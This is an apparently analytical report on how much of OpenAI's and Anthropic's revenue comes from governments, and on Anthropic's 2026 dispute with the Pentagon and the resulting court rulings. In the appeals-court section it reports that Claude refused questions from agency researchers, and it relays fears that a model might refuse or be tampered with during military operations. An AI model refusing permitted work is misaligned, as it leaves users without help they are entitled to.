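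California State University will pay OpenAI $13 million a year for three years, for up to 675,000 users, according to the news site LAist. That is about $19 per user per year, roughly a ninth of the normal government licence fee. The University of California will pay $1.2 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026). Its deal covers hundreds of thousands of people on ten campuses, but not the university's hospitals, at a few dollars per person per year. Together the two universities will pay $14.2 million a year, or 0.04% of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue.

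PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships* cited a report in The Information that OpenAI's Pentagon deal would probably bring in "just millions" of dollars over 15 months. At the time, OpenAI was projecting $30 billion of revenue for the year. The estimate comes from one unnamed source, but it is consistent with the $2 million that the Pentagon has obligated under its 2025 award.

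No total for usage charges is public. The table shows how much each of one million government users would have to spend for these charges to reach a given share of $35 billion. Agencies pay half price, so the same usage would cost twice as much at standard prices.

| Government share from usage | Total a year | Payment per user a year | Value at standard prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $35 million | $35 | $70 |
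| 0.5% | $175 million | $175 | $350 |
| 1% | $350 million | $350 | $700 |

An official who drafts a few letters a day is unlikely to use $700 worth of tokens in a year. Programmers could, because coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex read and write far more text than a person does in a chat. If 20,000 government programmers each used $500 worth of tokens a month, their employers would pay OpenAI $60 million a year at half price.

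The government share of OpenAI's revenue in 2026 seems most likely to fall between 0.1% and 0.5%. The two California university systems and the Pentagon alone probably account for around 0.05%, and OpenAI has other paying public customers. A share above 0.5% would require government users to spend, on average, more than nine times what California State pays per person, and the new federal usage charges apply only to the last three months of the year. Foreign governments are the biggest gap in this estimate. Large contracts with them could push the share above 0.5% but would give Washington no extra leverage.

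OpenAI's accounting may also make the government's share of its revenue look smaller. The research firm Sacra notes that OpenAI reports certain sales through partners such as Microsoft after subtracting the partner's share, so when an agency buys through such a partner, OpenAI may report less revenue than the agency paid.

### Why OpenAI sells so cheaply

The $1 offer was below cost, since a dollar would not pay for the computing that a single busy office uses. The half-price offer may not be, because OpenAI still makes money on each request if answering it costs less than half the standard price. OpenAI's overall losses do not show whether the offer is below cost, because they include the cost of developing new models. Either way, OpenAI can easily absorb the discount. The $180 million a year in the licence example is less than 2% of its $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter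 of 2026 alone.

One reason to sell cheaply is to get officials used to the product before they have to budget for it. The GSA has described OneGov in much the same way. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing service, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase, and called payment by use "the next logical step". In January 2025 OpenAI counted more than 90,000 users in over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Wants the U.S. Government to Use ChatGPT*. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed that more than a million government employees had access. The two counts are not directly comparable, since people with access may never log in. The discount also doesn't explain all of the growth in use, since some agencies would have bought ChatGPT at the normal price.

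Cheap basic access can also lead to sales of more expensive products. The University of California's fee covers basic models, and campuses pay an additional, discounted price for advanced ones. OpenAI prices its cybersecurity services for governments in a similar way. Verified agencies get half-price access to Daybreak Blue, a service for defending computer networks, but pay the standard commercial price for Daybreak Red, which covers more advanced work such as testing whether an attack would succeed. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it sees significant commercial opportunities in cybersecurity.

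Security approvals give OpenAI another reason to want many government users, because much of the cost of an approval is the same for ten users as for a million. A cloud service usually needs approval under FedRAMP, the federal security-review programme, before agencies can use it widely. OpenAI lists ChatGPT as approved at FedRAMP's low and moderate levels, while its models on Amazon's government cloud are also approved at the high level and at IL5, a Pentagon standard for sensitive data. The approvals also keep out competitors that cannot afford them.

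Government customers may also help OpenAI win private ones. The Information reported that this matters because government work may not be worth as much by itself, according to PYMNTS's summary. When OpenAI brought its government business under one name, it listed NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories among its earlier public customers. A bank worried about security may be reassured that the Treasury already uses the product.

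These reasons all depend on OpenAI's willingness to wait for revenue. In December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would now be the company's most important business measure, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He wanted the company to judge decisions by "time-discounted revenue", which gives later income less weight than immediate income. NTV reported that he also wanted most projects to produce results within about six months. The GSA agreement commits OpenAI to low prices for much longer than six months. Its managers may therefore put more effort into selling extra usage and advanced services to agencies than into signing up more users.

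### Agencies' dependence on OpenAI

Low prices can make agencies dependent on OpenAI even when it depends very little on their business. For example, an agency whose 10,000 staff each use $10 worth of tokens a month at standard prices would use only $100,000 worth a month in total.

| Period | Licence fees a year | Usage charges a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the $1 offer | $1 | none, assuming the offer covers all use | $1 |
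| October 2026 to December 2028 | none | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| From 2029, at today's standard prices | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | $3 million |

The agency's bill would rise fivefold in January 2029 without any change in how its staff work. OpenAI might well renew the discount, and competition has tended to push token prices down. But the agency would have to negotiate with a supplier that knows how much the agency's staff rely on the product.

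How hard it would be for an agency to stop using ChatGPT depends on what its staff do with it. They could easily draft letters with Claude or Gemini instead, but a whole process that relies on ChatGPT would be harder to replace. OpenAI says that Georgia's Department of Revenue used to need up to two weeks to digitise a tax form and now needs 15 minutes. The company chose this example to promote its product, and the time saved may not be typical. But if the department has since moved the people who did the work to other jobs, it can't easily go back to the old method.

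University of California faculty raised the related objection that a purchase can settle policy questions before anyone has debated them. The Academic Council, which represents faculty leaders, learned of the OpenAI deal on 21 October 2026 and asked the university to delay it, but the university went ahead in November. Greg Leazer, who teaches information studies at UCLA, called the purchase a new academic policy disguised as procurement. The university's president, James Milliken, replied that nobody has to use the tools and that the deal gives students and staff better privacy than their personal accounts do.

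The contracts give buyers some ways to leave. Agencies on the new federal terms have no minimum spending, so they can stop at any time, and California's departments can buy Claude at the same discount. California State can cancel its contract each year if it gives notice. The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic shows that even a large user can change suppliers within months, but the Pentagon had several alternatives on its networks and the staff to manage the move. A small county that has rebuilt its permit system around ChatGPT would probably find switching harder.

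## Anthropic's disclosed government share

Anthropic has told investors that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters story that Mint carried on 2 October 2026. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, so at that share agencies would have paid it less than $46 million that year.

Reuters took the figure from an unpublished copy of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters must have seen a later version, because its copy described export restrictions that the Commerce Department imposed in June and then lifted. Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November to add its third-quarter results.

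CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported that the public filing confirmed a series of Reuters stories about Anthropic's finances, but did not mention the government figure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which took its financial figures from the amended filing, did not report a change to that figure either. "Less than 1%" is therefore the best published figure, but it is Reuters' paraphrase of Anthropic's sentence, and small differences in wording could change which customers it covers.

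### Which year the figure covers

Reuters did not name the year, but it was probably 2025, the last full year for which Anthropic had accounts. The table shows what 1% of revenue would be worth in other periods. The third-quarter revenue figure comes from CNA, and the others come from the public filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

| Period | Revenue | Sold through cloud marketplaces | 1% of revenue |
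|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% (about $4.5 million) | $0.4 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% (about $124 million) | $3.9 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% ($2.16 billion) | $46 million |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% (about $7.8 billion) | $163 million |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | no published figure | $170 million |

If Anthropic meant the twelve months to September 2026, the limit would be about $350 million instead of $46 million. The percentage would be the same, but the estimate of how much money a government could withhold would be much higher.

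The 1% is also only an upper limit. In July 2025, the Pentagon obligated about $2 million to Anthropic under the agreement with the $200 million ceiling. If Anthropic recognised all of that money in 2025, it made up 0.04% of the year's revenue. The government share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue could therefore range from a few hundredths of 1% to just under 1%.

Governments supplied only a small share of Anthropic's revenue, even at the upper limit. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Each therefore paid at least twelve times as much as all government agencies combined. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, but the five largest together supplied about a quarter, or roughly $8.3 billion.

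### Which customers the figure covers

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that, in the letter that opens the prospectus, Anthropic's founders mention work with the US federal government, many state governments and US allies. The work includes child services, social security administration, cybersecurity and intelligence collection. Reuters' phrase "government agency contracts" would naturally cover all of these customers, though Anthropic may have meant only federal agencies, since the passage concerns its relations with Washington.

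It is less clear whether Anthropic's government share includes public universities and hospitals. They belong to the public sector, but few people would call a university a government agency, and a company sorting its customers might well classify universities as education customers. Leaving them out could lower the share slightly. OpenAI's contracts with the two California university systems are worth $14.2 million a year, and the same amount of university business would have added 0.3 percentage points to Anthropic's government share in 2025.

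### The forecast of more than $500 million

In a March 2026 court statement, Anthropic's head of public sector reported having expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026. The company made this forecast before the federal ban on its models and lowered it afterward. The original forecast is about eleven times the most that agencies could have paid Anthropic in 2025.

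The table divides $500 million by measures of Anthropic's size at different dates. The $47 billion run rate for May comes from Particle News and AlgeriaTech. Neither is a strong source, but annualizing second-quarter revenue gives a similar figure, $46.2 billion. The planned run rate of $27 billion is an estimate. It is three times the $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025, because Reuters reported that year that Anthropic aimed to nearly triple its revenue in 2026.

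| Measure of Anthropic's size | Amount | $500 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 5.6% |
| Run rate, February 2026 | about $14 billion | 3.6% |
| Run rate, March 2026 | $19 billion | 2.6% |
| Planned run rate, end of 2026 | up to $27 billion | 1.9% |
| Run rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | 1.1% |
| July–September 2026 revenue, times four | $67.8 billion | 0.7% |
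| Run rate, 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | 0.6% |

The February and March rows are closest to the date of the court statement, but their figures of 3.6% and 2.6% overstate the government share Anthropic expected. They divide a 2026 target by the run rate early that year, when the company expected all types of sales to grow. Dividing the target by the planned run rate gives a fairer figure of about 1.9%.

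Anthropic then grew about three times as fast as it had planned. Its third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still considered the quarter disappointing, based on a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion that Anthropic later replaced with $16.96 billion. The $500 million forecast is 1% of $50 billion, so it stopped conflicting with "less than 1%" once the run rate passed $50 billion, between May and the end of September.

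Annual recurring revenue is also a yearly pace at one date, so a company that reaches $500 million of it in December has earned much less than that during the year. If governments supplied a full 1% of Anthropic's $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025, or $90 million a year, and this pace rose evenly to $500 million by the end of 2026, Anthropic would recognise about $295 million of government revenue during 2026. Its total revenue for the year should be about $53 billion if the fourth quarter brings in $20 billion, a quarter of October's run rate. The government share would then be about 0.6%, even if the forecast is met in full.

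The term "annual recurring revenue" is also loose here. Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue from usage charges and only $789 million from subscriptions, so the public-sector forecast probably included usage that agencies had not committed to buy. In that case, it was closer to a projected run rate than to total signed contracts.

Part of the gap could also come from differences in which customers each figure counts. An executive responsible for the public sector might include universities, hospitals and sales through contractors, while the figure in the prospectus might cover only agencies that signed contracts. But this can't explain most of the gap. If agencies accounted for only half of the forecast, their share would still be $250 million, more than five times the 2025 limit. The forecast must have been based on very fast growth in government business.

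On the assumptions above, public-sector sales had to grow more than fivefold in a year while the whole company's sales tripled. This was plausible at the time because government revenue in 2025 was low. Part of the reason was that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had offered its product to federal agencies for $1, and the Pentagon had committed only 1% of its ceiling. Sales forecasts are often too optimistic, and Anthropic had a reason to present a high one in court, since higher expected revenue made the ban look more harmful. But its executives could face penalties for knowingly misleading a court, and the company's actual growth in 2026 makes a large target look more realistic than it did in March.

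The forecast cannot show what governments actually paid in 2026, because the ban came so early in the year. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The remaining workflows could have been the most expensive ones, but the Pentagon is unlikely to have increased its spending while leaving so quickly.

Agencies would supply about 0.1% of Anthropic's expected 2026 revenue if they paid $46 million, the same as the 2025 limit, and about 0.6% if Anthropic had met its original forecast. The true share probably lies between the two, nearer the lower one because of the ban, but it could be lower still if agencies paid much less than $46 million in 2025. These estimates leave out any government purchases that Anthropic records as commercial sales.

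### Sales through Amazon and Google

Those unrecorded purchases could be large, because Anthropic sells nearly half of its output through cloud providers. An agency that already runs its software on Amazon's cloud can choose Claude there and pay for it on its Amazon bill, without dealing with Anthropic's sales staff.

Customers bought $2.16 billion of Claude through Amazon and Google in 2025, which was 47% of Anthropic's revenue. Reuters calculated that the cloud providers' fees came to roughly $351 million, or about 16% of those sales. Anthropic also signed a cloud deal with Microsoft in November 2025, and sales through the three companies' marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

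Anthropic reports these sales gross, on the grounds that it sets the prices and delivers the service. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

Whether the fees are subtracted has little effect on the government share. Subtracting all of them would reduce Anthropic's 2025 revenue to about $4.24 billion. Even if every agency had bought directly from Anthropic, so that the fees reduced only total revenue, the upper limit on the government share would rise from 1% to about 1.1%.

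How Anthropic classifies agencies that buy through a marketplace matters much more. It could count their spending as government revenue, because Reuters reports that the company contracts directly with marketplace customers, so it should usually know who they are. But an agency may buy all its cloud services under one contract with Amazon or a reseller, and Anthropic's staff may not treat the Claude portion as a "government agency contract". Neither the published wording nor Reuters' explanation of how Anthropic books marketplace sales makes clear how it classifies these agencies.

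The next table shows how much the answer could matter. It assumes that government revenue in 2025 was at the $46 million limit and that this figure excluded all marketplace sales to public bodies.

| Public bodies' portion of marketplace sales | Amount left out | Highest possible government share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | 1.0% |
| 1% | $22 million | 1.5% |
| 2% | $43 million | 1.9% |
| 5% | $108 million | 3.4% |
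| 10% | $216 million | 5.7% |

The lower rows seem unlikely. At 10%, public bodies would have spent more than four times as much through the marketplaces as through all agency contracts combined, and Anthropic's public-sector staff would have had little reason to describe $500 million as a target for the following year. A share of 1% or 2% is more plausible. Public bodies may prefer the marketplaces more than private companies do, because the large cloud providers already have the security approvals that agencies require.

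### Sales through contractors

Anthropic's figure for government agency contracts almost certainly leaves out sales through contractors. When the Pentagon used Claude through Palantir's Maven system, its contract was with Palantir, so Anthropic's customer would have been Palantir, perhaps buying through a cloud marketplace.

No published source gives the amount Palantir spends on Claude for government work. Palantir earned about $2.4 billion from governments in 2025. If it had spent 2% of that on Claude, Anthropic would have received $48 million, slightly more than the most Anthropic could have earned from all its agency contracts. The 2% is hypothetical. Palantir uses several companies' models, and much of its government revenue comes from software that needs no language model. Still, spending by one contractor could double Anthropic's income from government work without changing the government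 figure in its prospectus.

Anthropic warned investors that the ban and the supply-chain-risk designation might cause "material revenue losses", a phrase companies use for losses large enough to affect an investor's decision. Losing every agency contract would cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue, which by itself would rarely count as material. The company was therefore probably also thinking of contractors and other commercial customers that might stop using Claude to protect their own government business.

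## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms

The losses Anthropic warned investors about began with a disagreement over how the US military could use Claude. Anthropic sued the government over what followed, and the lawsuit made public both sides' emails, internal memos and sworn statements. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts and rules mostly in Anthropic's favour.

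### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon added Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work and supplied through partner companies. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems.

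Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human making each decision. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

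In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts to buy AI. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own.

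Dario Amodei defended the two prohibitions in emails to Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate, so a use could be lawful and still do harm. He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, since a mistake could kill the wrong people. Anthropic had never tested Claude for either purpose.

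The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not control its decisions. Hegseth said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and Michael objected to terms that limited the military more than the law did. Michael also said that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. This objection has some weight, because a commander waiting for a supplier's permission during an attack would have a serious problem. But Anthropic had offered exceptions to loosen the prohibitions, and the court found no evidence that it wanted any other role in military decisions.

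The emails remained polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He probably would not have done so if Anthropic had valued the contract more than the two prohibitions.

### The deadline and the threats

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic executives on 24 February 2026. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

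Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said the Pentagon might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It would do so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders first.

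The California court considered these threats inconsistent because the designation treats a supplier as a danger, while the Act treats it as indispensable. An official could reasonably believe that a product is essential and its maker unreliable, but would then have little reason to force the maker to supply more of it. It is unclear whether the Act allows the government to rewrite a supplier's terms of use, and Hegseth did not try to use it that way. If the Act does allow this, the government could use it against a developer that earns nothing from the Pentagon.

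Anthropic did not change its position. On 26 February Amodei published a statement accepting that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also prohibited every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

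### OpenAI's deal

Hours after the Pentagon cut its ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. If OpenAI has described its terms correctly, the Pentagon accepted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the same issues over which its negotiations with Anthropic had failed.

One explanation is that OpenAI's limits are weaker. If The Intercept's reading is right, they are compatible with Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy. Amodei took a similar view in an internal memo that leaked to The Information, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accusing both OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He had just lost the customer to a competitor, and there is no sign that he had seen the full contract.

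He also gave a political explanation, writing that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company" lends this some support.

The remaining difference over wording may have been small. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing that they were "very close here". The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI had weakened Anthropic's bargaining position because the Pentagon no longer depended on Anthropic for a frontier model on classified networks. Anthropic kept negotiating for at least several more days but did not accept the clause as the Pentagon had first written it.

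### The ban and the designation

Civilian agencies acted quickly, though most had no part in the dispute. The General Services Administration removed Claude from the government's shared AI service and ended Anthropic's OneGov agreement. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

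Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and his letter reached Anthropic the following evening. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to apply the ban to defence contractors.

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and challenged the second designation in a federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March the California court issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred the government from enforcing the ban and the designation challenged there. The order did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

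Anthropic continued to work with the government while suing it. Before releasing Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, outside the company, it briefed senior officials at several agencies. It later gave government partners access and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model.

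The ban may have encouraged Anthropic to be generous, but it had sold Claude to agencies for $1 before the dispute. There is no evidence that it gave up either prohibition.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The dispute put at risk the Pentagon contract, Anthropic's other public-sector revenue, and its revenue from commercial customers with government ties. The revenue estimates come from Anthropic's complaint and its executives' court declarations, so they are one party's claims.

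| At risk | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| The July 2025 agreement | up to $200 million, with about $2 million committed | contract ceiling and obligations |
| Public-sector sales | $150 million, cut from a forecast of more than $500 million | annual recurring revenue expected in 2026 |
| Contracts with private companies, near term | "hundreds of millions of dollars" | not specified |
| All business with federal agencies and defence contractors | "multiple billions of dollars" | 2026 revenue |

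These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some business twice. The public-sector forecast may include the Pentagon's own purchases, and the estimate in billions includes almost everything else in the table.

Anthropic's public-sector forecast was still more than $350 million after the $150 million reduction, so the company did not expect to lose all its government customers. The ban covered only federal agencies, so states, cities and foreign governments could continue to buy Claude.

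Anthropic's executives told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California about several problems with commercial customers. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. More than a hundred business customers asked what the designation meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns. Law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

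The FDA contract is the only completed loss among these examples, and the executives did not name the partner. An enquiry from a worried customer may not lead to lost business. A separate brief from trade associations for government contractors gave some independent support, describing terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. But the associations also had a reason to exaggerate, because their members feared the government might treat them the same way.

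The estimate of multiple billions assumes the courts would leave all the restrictions in place. In that case, Anthropic expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers with Pentagon ties. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, and nearly all of it came from these customers, Anthropic must have expected them to bring in at least $2 billion in 2026 if it stood to lose all of that revenue, or $4 billion if it stood to lose half. Those amounts are 11% and 21% of its $19 billion run rate in March. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, so commercial customers with Pentagon ties could bring in ten or twenty times as much.

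These estimates may be too low for the ban that Hegseth announced. Amazon and Google, whose cloud marketplaces handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales, both sell to the military. A literal ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have ended the marketplace sales, along with the two companies' investment in Anthropic and the computing they supply to it. The Pentagon was unlikely to force two of its largest technology suppliers to choose between Anthropic and the military, but a smaller contractor could not be sure that the Pentagon would spare it.

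### Anthropic's growth after the ban

Anthropic's run rate rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. The government cited April and June news stories about the company's growth as evidence that the designation had not harmed its reputation.

The California court gave this evidence little weight because the preliminary injunction had suspended Hegseth's prohibition on 26 March, after only 27 days, when many contractors were still deciding what to do. Most of the growth came later, when customers could buy Claude without breaking the prohibition, so it shows little about what would have happened if the prohibition had continued.

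The total is also too large to show losses of the size Anthropic described. The run rate rose by about $33 billion in roughly three months, or about $370 million a day. Losing $150 million of annual recurring revenue would have offset less than half a day's growth, and a $2 billion loss between five and six days' growth. Even with the larger loss, the run rate would have more than tripled by the end of May.

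Nobody knows how quickly Anthropic would have grown without the dispute. Some companies probably delayed purchases or chose a competitor without telling Anthropic why. Others may have bought Claude because of the publicity. Anthropic could not separate these effects from the rapid growth in overall demand for AI.

The growth shows that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying, and the appeals court in Washington left the second designation in force, but Anthropic's run rate more than tripled.

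### The California ruling

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as one claim against agencies that had taken only interim measures.

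Hegseth's order to contractors mattered most to commercial customers. The designation relied on Section 3252 of Title 10, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems and from products that contractors buy for those systems. The law does not cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally, such as its own payroll software, and it does not let the Secretary stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier.

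The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the wider prohibition, and its lawyers asked the court to assume that he therefore could not have meant what he wrote. The court declined because Hegseth had issued the order in unqualified terms with immediate effect and had never withdrawn it, and the government had refused to agree to an injunction against it. The Pentagon also chooses its contractors, so it could have enforced the prohibition quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it.

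The court also rejected the designation itself. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The court read this as covert tampering, which is unlike a public disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

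The government's explanation also changed during the case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model after the Pentagon installs it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government did not contest this, but argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, although it had no evidence that the company planned to.

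The ruling removed the threat to most of Anthropic's commercial revenue. It did not restore the company's business with the Pentagon, and the government could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The appeal in Washington

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. The California court struck one down. A month later, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court had upheld the other. News reports on the case can therefore seem to conflict even when they are correct.

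The Washington case concerns the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). On 8 April, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They expedited the case and heard oral argument on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

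The decision depended largely on the wording of FASCSA. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", whereas FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product. The majority concluded that a supplier could create such a risk without hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit Pentagon operations even if the company did nothing to the model after delivery.

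Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had suggested that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The majority thought it was reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could cost lives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that FASCSA also required malicious intent.

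The California court had found both incidents less serious. The first appears to have occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where researchers were using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. In the second, an Anthropic executive talking with a software supplier had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

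| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural errors | serious | harmless |
| Decision | against the designation, 27 August 2026 | for the designation, 25 September 2026 |
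| Position in late November 2026 | permanent injunction in force | designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

The two courts had the same basic facts but disagreed about the government's motive. Anthropic's refusal and criticism happened together, so it is difficult to say which mattered more. Anthropic had publicly advocated AI safety for years without punishment, which suggests that the dispute would not have started without the refusal. But the Pentagon did not mention a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. If refusing the "lawful use" clause was enough, other developers could also face exclusion, even if they refused quietly.

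Lawyers also disagree somewhat about what the Washington ruling requires of contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the restrictions as an active compliance requirement. Mondaq notes that a contractor must remove Anthropic's products, or certify that it does not use them, only if a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing. A contractor can keep using Claude for unrelated commercial work but may have to remove it from Pentagon work at short notice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create this risk.

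On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the ruling stands unless the full court changes it.

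After the Washington ruling, Anthropic still rejected the Pentagon's terms. It continued its appeal and left the remaining Pentagon business to its competitors.

### The June 2026 export restriction

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of some of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers, including American ones. The department did not need a contract with Anthropic to do this, because export controls apply to a product whether or not the government buys it. Violating them can be a crime.

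US export law can cover a foreign national who receives controlled technology inside the United States, so an export rule can affect American customers too. A company that sells access over the internet would struggle to check every user's nationality, which may be why Anthropic withdrew the models completely.

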